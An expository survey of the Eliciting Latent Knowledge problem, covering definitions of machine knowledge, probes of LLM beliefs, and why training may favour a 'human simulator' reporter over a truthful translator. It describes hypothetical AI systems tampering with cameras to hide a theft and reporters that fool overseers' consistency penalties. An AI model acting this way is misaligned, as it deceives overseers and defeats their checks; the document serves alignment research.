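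If *V* contains every possible decoder, the measure equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power can decrypt a message, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. A reader with realistic computing power can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about networks, whose activations may hold a lot of information about a property but little usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear. It also considers a conditional version, which measures the usable information one variable adds to what another already provides. When the other variable is the input, this corresponds to the no-access baseline.

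Usable information also has a practical advantage over mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate from samples when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information, and the bound gets looser as *V* becomes more complex.

Usable information, however, is an average over many inputs, while the evaluators in ELK want to know about one plan. Someone must also still choose *V*.

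### Pricing the reader

A post on the Alignment Forum about how much computation ELK requires approaches the choice differently, by penalizing the reader's size and running time. It distinguishes three levels of knowledge. At level 3, the most generous, the predictor knows whatever anyone could infer from its activity. If it knows how a row of dominoes is arranged, it also knows how they will fall, even if it never worked that out. This would be a safe definition, since overseers don't mind a reporter that tells them too much. But the reporter would have to simulate the world in arbitrary detail, which would take too much computation to be practical.

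Level 2 requires that a computationally close version of the system could report the fact. For example, someone who owns a book explaining an excellent sorting algorithm knows how to sort quickly, in the practical sense that she can look it up, but someone who owns an encrypted copy of the book does not.

The writer's provisional formal version is called L-knowledge. A program reads the predictor's execution trace, which is the full record of its computation on an input, and outputs two bits. The first bit indicates whether the program can decide the fact in this situation. If it can, the second bit gives the answer. Let *K* be the length of the program in bits and *T* the number of steps it takes. The predictor has L-knowledge of the fact in this situation if the first bit is "yes" and

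*K + log T < L*

The first bit allows the program to opt out. The predictor might register tampering with the camera but not with the door sensors. Without an opt-out, the program would have to be right in every situation, so a predictor with a single blind spot would count as knowing nothing. Requiring the program to be right only in the situation at hand would be too weak, because either a very short program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" would meet that requirement.

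The opt-out doesn't remove this loophole completely. A program can recognise one particular situation, print the right answer there, and opt out everywhere else, like a table for the rock with a single row. Such a program has to be long or slow enough to recognise the situation, but for a large enough *L* the predictor will still count as knowing everything. The writer thinks this is acceptable, again because a definition that includes too much is safe. The writer is more worried that real knowledge might fail to be L-knowledge, and can't rule that out.

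To see how the price works, suppose that the fact is written in a file within the trace. A program of 300 bits can read the file and find the fact in 2²⁰ steps, about a million. With logarithms to base 2, the cost is 300 + 20 = 320. Now suppose that the file is encrypted with an unknown key of 128 bits. One program tries all 2¹²⁸ keys, which takes 2¹⁴⁸ steps. Another has the right key written into it, which makes it 128 bits longer. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the first program can recognise the right plain text when it sees it, at no significant extra cost.)

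| Program | *K* (bits) | *T* (steps) | *K* + log₂ *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a plain file | 300 | 2²⁰ | 320 |
| Tries every key | 300 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 448 |
| Contains the key | 428 | 2²⁰ | 448 |

If *L* is 400, the predictor knows the contents of the plain file but not those of the encrypted one. The two ways of breaking the encryption count equally because each extra bit of program counts as much as a doubling of the running time. If the predictor decrypts the file to make its forecast, the plain text appears somewhere in the trace, and the program only needs its address. Even among a trillion places, an address takes about 40 bits, so the total is about 360, which is below *L*, and the fact counts as known.

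Of the two programs that score 448, the one that tries every key would take about 10¹⁹ years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, while the one that contains the key finishes almost at once. But somebody has to find the second program first, and without further clues this means trying the keys. The writer raises this as a general problem. L-knowledge means that the right translator takes little compute to run once we have it, but finding it may still be intractable.

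Level 1 is meant to deal with this by requiring that the predictor know what it knows. The writer imagines being convinced that water consists of tiny demons while making exactly the same predictions as chemistry. In some sense a person like this knows the chemistry, since a slightly different version of them could report it, but they are not aware that they know it. To deceive somebody about a fact, a system would need to know that it could have told the truth. A method that worked only at level 1 might therefore eliminate deception without solving the harder versions of ELK, and might be easier to find. The writer had no idea how to formalise level 1.

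### Knowledge that is imperfect or unused

L-knowledge also allows no errors. A program that gives the right answer 95% of the time does not count, though we would normally say that a weather forecaster with this record knows a lot about the weather. The writer mentions a relaxed version that would allow some errors, but doesn't develop it.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as a matter of degree. For a given question, a function uses information from a language model to score a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. The model's knowledge, relative to this function, is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. With two correct and three wrong answers there are six pairs, and if the function ranks five of them correctly, the knowledge is 5/6. An external function may use only the probabilities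 the model gives to its outputs, while an internal function may also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal function clearly does better than every external one.

The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The internal function was a linear classifier trained on other questions. It measured 40% more knowledge than the external functions on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Some of the gap may come from the classifier's training, which the external functions did not have. Still, a very simple classifier can pick out facts that asking the model would not reveal.

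Whether the model knows the answers it never gives depends on whether it must use a fact in order to know it. Christiano, replying to the post on the three levels, said that it must. On his account, a model knows the value of *X* when it actually behaves differently depending on *X* in order to get a lower loss. A reporter has to report less under this definition than under level 2, because the definition excludes facts that a short program could read off but the model never uses. The definition also differs from level 1, since a model's behaviour can depend on an estimate of *X* without the model being aware of that dependence. On this view, a fact that a classifier can find in a model's activations is knowledge only if the model uses it somewhere, perhaps when it predicts other text on the subject. Christiano also hoped that the requirement would limit how complex the translator can be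 relative to the predictor. He conceded that the requirement isn't well defined, and called this the main way in which ELK itself isn't well defined.

The choice of definition matters for the failures that overseers want to catch. In one of the post's examples, the AI launches itself and the diamond into space while every sensor reading stays normal. In another, a burglar steals the diamond using an undetectable exploit, and the AI understands this but does nothing because its reward is unaffected. A definition based on use suits the first example, where the plan depends on the hidden fact. In the second, it may miss facts that the AI could easily have taken into account but didn't, which L-knowledge would include. The writer conjectures that any fact on which an AI's plans importantly depend is also L-knowledge for some fairly low *L*. If so, a reporter that covered L-knowledge would catch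 both failures. Nobody in the discussion offered a proof, but the decrypted file suggests why the conjecture is plausible, since a system that uses a fact will often have computed it in a readable form on the way.

### When a language model believes something

Philosophers who study language models similarly emphasize use. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) observes that researchers locate and edit facts inside models without clearly defining the knowledge they attribute to them. It proposes using Davies's (1990) notion of tacit knowledge, understood as a structure in the model that may causally explain its performance.

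Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would justify calling something in a language model a belief. We can test what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. Researchers can, however, read and change everything inside the model, so they look for an internal mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the objection that a system trained only to predict the next word can't have beliefs. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we still track the truth because doing so helps us reproduce.

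They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when somebody rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

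A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects truth, because researchers can only check accuracy on settled facts. On such facts, being true coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most scientists. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

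Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent set of beliefs can't include both answers. However, what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth, so coherence alone may not tell them apart. Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, since a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would be hard to read. There is already some evidence that models might do this. The direction in a model's activations that separates true from false seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

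ELK can't rely on these three standards because the human simulator meets all of them. It is accurate on every question the overseers can check, is as coherent as the viewer it copies, and works the same way for diamonds, doors and cameras.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and observe the output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If it picks the umbrella, but switches to the newspaper when researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. The test is difficult because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals, and true beliefs are as useful to a deceptive model as to an honest one.

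The test for use counts against the human simulator in the SmartVault, because the predictor doesn't need a viewer's opinion to forecast what a camera will show. Language models are a harder case because they learn from text that people wrote. People write what they believe, so a model needs to track common opinion to predict their words, and a representation of common opinion could also pass the test. Researchers can distinguish it from a representation of truth only on questions where common opinion is wrong and they know the right answer, but ELK is about questions where they don't know the right answer.

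## How complex must a direct translator be?

If the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every question that people can label correctly, trainers need another way to tell them apart, and size is an obvious candidate. The translator is like a dictionary that matches each human concept to the corresponding part of the predictor's state. The simulator has to contain everything a person uses to draw a conclusion from footage, including what thieves do, how cameras fail, how these facts bear on one another, and how to weigh them. We would therefore expect the translator to be smaller.

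Christiano and colleagues turn this intuition into a training method by adding a regularizer, which is a penalty on one kind of solution. The trainers then minimise

*error on the labelled questions + λ × complexity of the reporter*

where the number λ sets how heavily complexity counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same error, so the less complex one has the lower total. Common penalties of this kind include weight decay, which discourages large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail. Neither measures description length exactly. Christiano and colleagues don't choose among them, because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially all of them.

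### A dictionary with no maximum size

The size of the human simulator depends only on the human's model of the world, so it stays the same even if developers build a predictor a thousand times larger. But the translator has to describe how the larger predictor represents each human concept, and there is no obvious limit to how long that description can get.

Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, the translation may be fairly short. It probably gets longer if the predictor models molecules instead, then atoms, then the fields of fundamental physics. They concede that the example isn't realistic and that this progression can't continue forever, since the physical world has only finite complexity. They expect other mismatches between human and machine concepts to lengthen the translation too, and they thought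 the networks of 2021 were complicated enough that a translator for them might already have to be long.

Training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question, can help the translator. A translator that reports only where diamonds are needs just the entries for diamonds and places, while a simulator still needs most of the human's model to answer the same question well. Even one trustworthy reporter would be useful, because trainers could require a more general reporter to agree with it. But this only raises the size at which the translator loses its advantage, since even a single entry can grow without limit.

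### Gliders and cells

To make the argument precise, Christiano and colleagues move it to the Game of Life, a toy universe devised by the mathematician John Conway. (An earlier attempt at this case, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, came out of a week's work with Christiano.) The universe is a flat grid of cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, and all cells change together at each step:

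- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The predictor has learned these rules. Its internal state is a probability distribution over histories, where a history specifies which cells are alive at every step. When observations arrive, the predictor discards each history that would have produced different observations, then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one.

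Humans in this universe see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the counts with a short list of objects. The list has five specific objects, A to E, and two catch-all categories for confusing regions, Active and Stable. Object D, for example, has size five and moves diagonally, so when it crosses from one block into the next, the first count falls by five and the second rises by five. Players of the game call an object like this a glider. In the humans' model, two objects that collide become Active, and an Active region emits a D on 2% of steps. Humans reason much as the predictor does, but over histories of objects instead of cells.

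Now somebody asks for the probability that there is a D at a certain place and time. Each human object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells, so the direct translator looks up the pattern for D and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. If *p(w)* is the probability the predictor gives to history *w*, the answer is

*Σ p(w)*, summed over the histories *w* that contain the pattern.

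The human simulator works out the counts *c(w)* that a human would see in each history, and then the probability *q(D | c(w))* that a human who saw those counts would give to a D. Its answer is

*Σ p(w) × q(D | c(w))*, summed over all histories *w*.

Suppose some other arrangement of cells changes the counts exactly as a D would. The predictor gives this decoy a probability of 0.9 and a real D only 0.1, while a human who saw the counts would be 95% sure of a D. The translator answers 0.1 and the simulator answers 0.95. (These probabilities are invented.) The decoy has the same effect as the screen in front of the SmartVault's camera.

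Checking a location for a pattern and computing counts from cells both take little code, so most of the translator's length is its dictionary of patterns. Most of the simulator's length is the human's list of objects, their behaviour and the associated probabilities. If D were a spaceship of a million cells instead of a glider, the translator would have to store every cell. The human's list would still describe it as moving diagonally, and would need only about 20 bits to record the new size. Christiano and colleagues therefore take the translator's length to grow in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns, and the simulator's to grow more slowly. For large enough patterns, the translator may then be longer than the simulator.

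An example with invented numbers shows where the order changes. Suppose the human's model takes 5,000 bits to write down, and the human's list has six objects with patterns. The translator stores each pattern using one bit per cell to record whether the cell is alive or dead.

| Cells per pattern | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 5,000 | Translator |
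| 833 | 4,998 | 5,000 | Translator |
| 834 | 5,004 | 5,000 | Simulator |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 5,000 | Simulator |

The crossing is at 5,000 / 6, or about 833 cells per pattern. With a separate reporter for D alone, the crossing would be at 5,000 cells if that reporter's simulator still needed the whole human model.

This calculation keeps the human's model fixed, while Christiano and colleagues allow it to grow, though more slowly than the patterns. The translator then stays shorter up to a larger pattern size, but it still eventually becomes longer. For example, if the human's model takes 5,000 + 50√*n* bits for patterns of *n* cells, the translator stays shorter up to about 1,111 cells.

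The calculation also assumes that nobody can compress the patterns, which is more doubtful. A large pattern may have a short description because it repeats a smaller one. Even an irregular pattern may have a short description in terms of what it does. For example, a program could contain the rules of the game and the human's description of D, try patterns in order of size, and return the first one that behaves like a D. This program would hardly get longer as D got bigger. But 834 cells have about 10²⁵¹ possible arrangements, so the program would take impossibly long to run.

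Christiano and colleagues consider a more practical version of this idea. A few facts, such as that diamond is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, might be enough to single out diamond among configurations of quarks. The translator would then need less of the human's knowledge than the human simulator does. But the search must somehow exclude the human simulator, which also fits those facts. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* similarly tries to locate a glider without storing its pattern, by searching for the reason behind particular correlations in the predictor's output.

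According to an argument that circulated on the Alignment Forum, a direct translator could have a short description in general. If a list of correct answers to questions beyond human ability, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, is enough to single out a truthful reporter, then that reporter has a description no longer than the list plus a search procedure. The writer who relayed the argument thought it might well be right but offered little comfort, because a short description can require a tremendous amount of computation. Training searches over neural networks, and the same reporter might be huge when written as one.

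### Looking up an answer or working it out

A penalty on running time looks more promising. To answer even one question about the diamond, the human simulator has to infer what happened from the footage, while the direct translator can use what the predictor has already inferred.

If the translator had to do a fixed share of the predictor's work, this penalty would fail in the same way as the penalty on length. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. A translator that consults only one node in a million would still consult ten million, and a simulator with a small enough human model could finish sooner. The same problem arises in the Game of Life, where the translator has to check every cell in an object's pattern to find the object. Christiano and colleagues assume that human observations get coarser as the objects get larger, so the time the human's inference takes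 grows more slowly than the objects do. For large enough objects, checking the cells takes longer than imitating the human.

The human's inference often takes a lot of computation, which this comparison ignores. Inferring causes from footage can take exponentially long, much like trying every key to a cipher. The human simulator only has to do well enough to match the labels, but on a hard question even this might require a long search through possible explanations. The translator can avoid repeating that work by using inferences the predictor already makes to forecast the footage. As AI systems get better at difficult inferences, the translator can reuse more of their work, so its advantage might last however large the predictor becomes.

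However, this helps only if inferring the answers to the labelled questions from the footage takes a lot of computation. If a quick look at the footage is enough, the simulator's running time on those questions is roughly constant, and a large enough predictor makes the translator slower than the simulator. The questions can also be too hard. The predictor could be unable to answer a question that depends on breaking strong encryption, which would leave the translator with nothing to look up. The predictor must therefore have already computed the answer, and the person who writes the label must know it, perhaps because she staged the scene. There must also be no shortcut that speeds up the simulator more than switching to translation would.

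Christiano and colleagues could neither show that such a set of questions exists nor rule it out, but they found more hope here than in any of the counterexamples they had already described. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter uses translation as only one of several methods. That reporter would still contain a translator, and they think getting a translator to appear at all may be the hardest part.

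### Arbitrarily complex compared with what?

The Alignment Forum post that introduced L-knowledge, a definition of knowledge by the length and running time of the program that reads it, begins with a complaint about this counterexample. It argues that if the right translation can be arbitrarily complex to compute, ELK is intractable and the best anyone could hope for is an approximation. A later post on the same forum explains that any training process searches only up to some level of complexity, and the translator might be above it. The first post asks for either an argument that the translation can't be too complex or a strong argument that it can, in which case ELK would have to aim lower. It also notes that a successful method would often settle the matter by itself. A search usually has to run each candidate to evaluate it, so a proof that the search finishes quickly would also show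 that the winning translator runs quickly, at least on the training data.

One reader replied that a solution might be computable but impractical, like exact inference in a large Bayes net. Such a solution would not satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who require the finished system to run about as fast as the original predictor and to take a similar amount of computation to train.

Christiano replied that the translator can be arbitrarily complex, but probably not arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. If it always has 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, it grows without limit as the predictor grows, yet learning both is hardly harder than learning the predictor alone. The post's writer had already assumed that complexity was relative to the predictor.

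Christiano expected a bound on the translator's complexity because, in his view, a predictor knows a fact only if it uses the fact to lower its loss. He hoped but did not prove that the translator would then need to be no more complex than the part of the predictor that uses the fact this way, plus an amount that depends only on the human's model.

Even if the bound holds and the translator is tractable, a complexity penalty can still favor the simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator always has a complexity of 10⁸ units and the translator always has 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. If the predictor's complexity is 10¹⁰, the translator's is 10⁷, and the penalty favors the translator. If the predictor's is 10¹², the translator's is 10⁹, and the penalty favors the simulator, although the translator still adds only 0.1% to the whole system. Whether the translator is intractable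 depends on its complexity relative to the predictor, but the penalty compares it with the simulator, so Christiano can be right about the bound while the counterexample stands.

Whether the bound is plausible also depends on how complexity is measured. In the Game of Life, it looks plausible for running time, because the predictor must track every cell at every step, while the translator checks a pattern's cells only at the time in question. It looks less plausible for description length, because the rules fit in three lines but a pattern that arises from them can be arbitrarily large. However, a good predictor must also describe which starting states are likely, and that description may be long. The program that searches for a D does meet Christiano's bound on description length, since it consists of little more than the rules and part of the human's model, but it would never finish.

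### Answers the predictor hasn't worked out

The later post argues that Christiano's bound holds only if the reporter is limited to what the predictor explicitly represents. For example, the predictor may represent the positions of the diamond and the vault walls, but the reporter has to compare them to say whether the diamond is inside the vault. This calculation is trivial, but others may not be, and people can always ask a harder question. The post also rejects using Christiano's definition of knowledge to avoid this problem, because that definition may leave out the facts the evaluators want, such as what happens behind a screen that covers the camera.

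The objection is stronger for running time than for description length. People know how to compare a location with the position of a wall, so the instructions for doing so belong to the human's model, which Christiano's bound already includes. The same is true of multiplying two numbers or trying every key to a cipher. The instructions are short in each case, but following them can take arbitrarily long if there is no limit on the questions.

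The post therefore proposes limiting the questions. It breaks a question into simpler ones, and keeps breaking those down until it reaches questions whose answers are already in the predictor. The complexity of answering the original question is then at most the total complexity of all the steps. This gives an upper bound, usually a loose one, for any finite list of questions. The owner of the SmartVault might need only "Is the diamond in the vault?" and a few follow-up questions for odd cases.

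This works if the breakdown ends in something the predictor represents. The post assumes that the predictor's ready answers include the human's, or at least that the reporter can get those answers with little added complexity. But in the Game of Life, a person would stop the breakdown at "there is a D here", while the predictor represents only cells. Getting from the cells to the D is the translation whose complexity was in dispute, so the post assumes much of what the bound should establish.

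The post takes another argument from an earlier set of observations about ELK. We can think of any training method as a ranking of possible reporters and a set of labelled questions. The labels rule out some reporters, and the method selects the highest-ranked one that remains. If complexity is unlimited, there are infinitely many possible reporters, and their prior probabilities must add up to one. An arbitrarily complex translator must then have an arbitrarily small prior probability, unless somebody already knows which reporter it is.

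Limiting complexity leaves a finite list of reporters to choose from, but the right choice still depends on the predictor. Two predictors might forecast the same footage even though only one of them represents that a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. A method that ranks reporters without regard to the predictor might find the translator for one predictor and the simulator for another. In the Game of Life calculation, for example, preferring the shorter reporter selects the translator when patterns have 800 cells and the simulator when they have 900. A commenter doubted one step of the argument, saying that a translator attached to the wrong predictor would probably produce nonsense and not a human simulation. That seems right, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that step, because a fixed ranking can go wrong even if the trainers train a new reporter for each predictor.

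The earlier observations also suggest two ways ELK might still work in practice. The predictor's concepts may be close enough to human ones to keep the translator small, which experiments could test. Or human scientists, with help from AI, may be able to keep up with what predictors learn using an acceptable amount of resources, leaving little for a translator to reveal.

### If the predictor already models people

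The argument so far assumes that the simulator must include its own copy of the human's model. But a predictor that forecasts a world with people in it needs a good model of how they think and what they will say. The reporter reads the predictor's internal states, so it may be able to use that model instead of building one. Christiano and colleagues consider this reuse almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together.

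The simulator then becomes much shorter. Suppose locating the human model inside the predictor and feeding it the footage takes 300 bits instead of the 5,000 in the earlier calculation. With six patterns, the translator is shorter only when there are fewer than 50 cells per pattern. Reuse can also reduce the translator's advantage in running time. If the predictor has already computed what a viewer will conclude, perhaps because it has to predict what the viewer says next, the simulator can look up its answer just as the translator does.

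Another Alignment Forum post explains why the predictor would hold the human's fallible judgement in such a convenient form. If the predictor's world contains a person who looks at things and says whether they are trees, the predictor needs the procedure that person uses, which accepts a good enough fake, to forecast the answers. It has much less use for the concept of a tree that the person would form after years of studying biology. So the concept the overseers want may be missing, or scattered through the predictor's other calculations, while the concept that includes convincing fakes is ready to use. It wouldn't be enough for the predictor to understand that people mean real trees. The post compares this to a person in a room with a simulation of every molecule, who may understand that you want to know what is really there and still have to find it among the molecules.

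Christiano had this kind of reuse in mind in his earlier work on honest answers, but he and his colleagues set it aside in favour of the simulator that builds its own human model. Even if trainers found a way to stop the reporter from borrowing the predictor's model of people, the reporter could still learn to simulate people by itself, and for a large enough predictor this would be simpler than translating. A method that prevents independent simulation would have to rely on something other than simplicity, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to work about equally well against a reporter that borrows. The independent simulator also requires fewer assumptions, since it can arise even if the predictor has never modelled a person.

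They also considered whether the human model inside the predictor could help the translator. A reporter that describes how people think also describes part of the predictor, so trainers might give it credit for the bits this saves in describing the predictor. But the human simulator describes how people answer questions just as completely as the translator does, so it earns the same credit. The translator would have to make up the difference in complexity by helping to describe the parts of the predictor that don't model people.

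## Can training be made to prefer the direct translator?

Penalties on a reporter's size or running time stop favouring the direct translator once the predictor becomes large enough. Trainers can still try to collect labels that a human simulator gets wrong, or penalise some other property that distinguishes it from the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues analysed both approaches theoretically, and for each proposal they found a bad reporter that it would not rule out.

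### Better labels

Having a human operator stage tampering and label it herself fails because a reporter can check for every trick a human might have thought of. To catch that reporter, the training data must include tricks that no unaided human could devise. The operator might manage this with AI assistants that run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain what they find. For example, she could then stage and correctly label an attack that depends on a quirk of transistors.

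Nobody yet knows how to build such assistants safely, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that somebody does. They object that science may need more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge, because gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the predictor's forecasts, while science advances through changes that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The assistants may therefore use up the small amount of extra computation that ELK allows before they have explained everything the predictor relies on. The new bad reporter answers as a person would after learning whatever the assistants could teach within that limit. Its answers match every label, but it misses tampering that depends on anything that person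 would not know.

A more speculative method, imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to find knowledge the operator lacks. Trainers first teach a model to forecast what the operator would predict if she accepted a change to her understanding of the world. They then search for the change that would make her predictions most accurate, penalizing changes she finds improbable. She adopts that change and uses it to operate the vault and label the footage.

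The most accurate picture of the world may contain no diamonds or thieves. The operator would then have excellent forecasts of the footage but no way to say where the diamond is. If the word "diamond" remained but its meaning changed, that would be at least as bad, because she might not notice.

Christiano and colleagues compare her position to the one we would be in if aliens simulating our universe handed us the code. Working out the code from scratch might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With the code running in front of us, we might need only a few years to match its parts to ordinary objects, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. If people could recognise the right match, trainers could reward a reporter for finding it. But nobody can say how a person would recognise it in an arbitrary model, so getting better labels this way still requires solving the translation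 problem.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on answers cannot by itself guarantee honesty. In their formal model, an answer is honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward however conditions change. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator's guesses are always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside training, then any training strategy that does not favor one robustly capable system over another may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

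In one of their examples, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. These two behaviours differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The result is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. In that case, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator. This agrees with Yudkowsky's expectation about labelling errors.

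The first theorem depends mainly on the indifference condition. A strategy with no preference among equally successful systems can, more or less by definition, produce any of them. The theorem is still informative because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The human simulator is therefore a threat even when their concepts match. A strategy that penalizes the reporter for how it works internally is not indifferent in this sense, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

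### Reading too late, or fitting too many predictors

The predictor computes the predicted footage last, after working out the facts behind it. A human simulator needs the footage, so it relies on more of the predictor's computation than the direct translator, which needs only the facts. Trainers could let the reporter choose which activations to read, and penalize it for all the computation that produced them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

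Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has predicted whether the screen rips, because that determines what a viewer will believe.

However, the predictor can also work out what a viewer will believe before it works out the truth. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera so well that no viewer will notice, and steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Suppose also that the predictor works out the tampering at step 20, the theft at step 60 and the finished footage at step 100 (the numbers are invented). The translator needs 60 steps and the ordinary simulator needs 100. But another reporter stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that a viewer will think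 so. It needs only 20 steps, and answers that the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training examples, training may produce this reporter.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers. The translator is fitted to a particular predictor. For example, it might test for a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, so it would produce gibberish if somebody rearranged the predictor's internals. The simulator would still give plausible answers because it uses only the footage, so it would receive a larger penalty.

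This amounts to giving the reporter credit for helping to describe the predictor. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to write down, and only eight possible predictors work with a certain translator. Given the translator, three more bits are enough to pick out the right predictor. The 997 bits saved can offset the length of a long translator.

A bad reporter can get the same credit by memorising the predictor. Before answering, it compares a randomly chosen part of the predictor with its memorised copy. If they match, it simulates a viewer; otherwise it outputs nonsense. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score, and the check takes hardly any time. The copy takes up space, but not much if the predictor applies a few rules over and over, as in the Game of Life. Christiano and colleagues still think the penalty is promising when the predictor is much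 more complex than the reporter, which they think is the typical case.

### Answers that don't fit together

A human simulator gives a convincing answer about each plan separately, but its answers across many plans may be inconsistent. For instance, trainers might compare two nearly identical plans, only one of which involves obvious tampering. They should be suspicious if the reporter mentions tampering only where a viewer could see it.

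Christiano and colleagues also give a statistical example. A thief will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over all plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Now let *X* be an innocent-looking feature of a plan, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly. This can corrupt neighbouring locations, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor models this effect, so given *X* it puts the chance of tampering at 49%. A human can notice *X* but attaches no importance to it, and still puts the chance of tampering at 1%. Both put the chance that the vault stops the thief at 1%.

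Given *X*, the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in about 50% of cases. The human simulator predicts how a person would explain this footage. A person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator reports each in about half of these cases, or about 25% of all plans with *X*. It rarely reports both, because either explanation makes the other unnecessary. A person would assign both together a probability of 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, compared with 2% for a safe-looking diamond. The simulator therefore reports both in about 0.5% of the cases where the diamond looks safe, or about 0.25% of all plans with *X*.

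| Among plans with *X* | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Reports that the diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Would report both if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.25% |
| Actually reports both | 0.49% | about 0.25% |

The translator's two answers are independent, while the simulator's are strongly anti-correlated. In reality the translator's answers might be anti-correlated too, for example if the vault only has the resources for either tampering or defence. The simulator's would still be more strongly anti-correlated, as long as the diamond looks safe more often than people expect given *X*. If it looks safe less often than they expect, the simulator's error goes the other way. Trainers can check which case they are in by counting how often the diamond looks safe, and then penalise the correlation that a simulator would produce.

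A bad reporter can correct for this by starting with the simulator's answers, looking for features like *X* that would expose it, and shifting its answers to cancel the correlation. In the example, it could report tampering in 29.3% of plans with *X* and a safe diamond in 29.3%, with both in 8.6%, which makes the two answers independent. Together they account for a safe-looking diamond in 50% of plans, as the predictor forecasts, although the diamond is actually safe in only 1%. A person can't easily reject these figures, because the footage shows that *X* helps with either tampering or defence, but not which.

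To make the correction, the reporter has to determine whether people expect too many safe-looking diamonds or too few. This seems to require running the predictor on several inputs, which takes more computation as the predictor grows. But a rough model only slightly better than the human's might be enough. If the human's model has size *N*, the rough model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*, the reporter can run the rough model many times using much less computation than translation requires.

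Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check may give direct translation a large advantage. In an encouraging parallel from complexity theory, a checker with little computing power can verify many more claims by questioning two powerful provers separately than by questioning one, because the two can't coordinate their answers. A reporter that doesn't know which other plans the trainers will look at would have similar trouble keeping its answers consistent.

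Even a penalty that a bad reporter can beat may be useful. If the easiest way to beat it is to translate and then apply some shortcuts, the bad reporter must contain a translator. Trainers might then use imitative generalization to have people, with AI help, do the reporter's task themselves. They would learn the translator and the shortcuts in a form they could use, and could then drop the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues put the chance of improving the penalties this far at less than 50%.

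### The 2022 prize

Entrants in the contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in early 2022 proposed many more penalties of this kind. ARC awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. At a high level, ARC had already considered most entrants' approaches.

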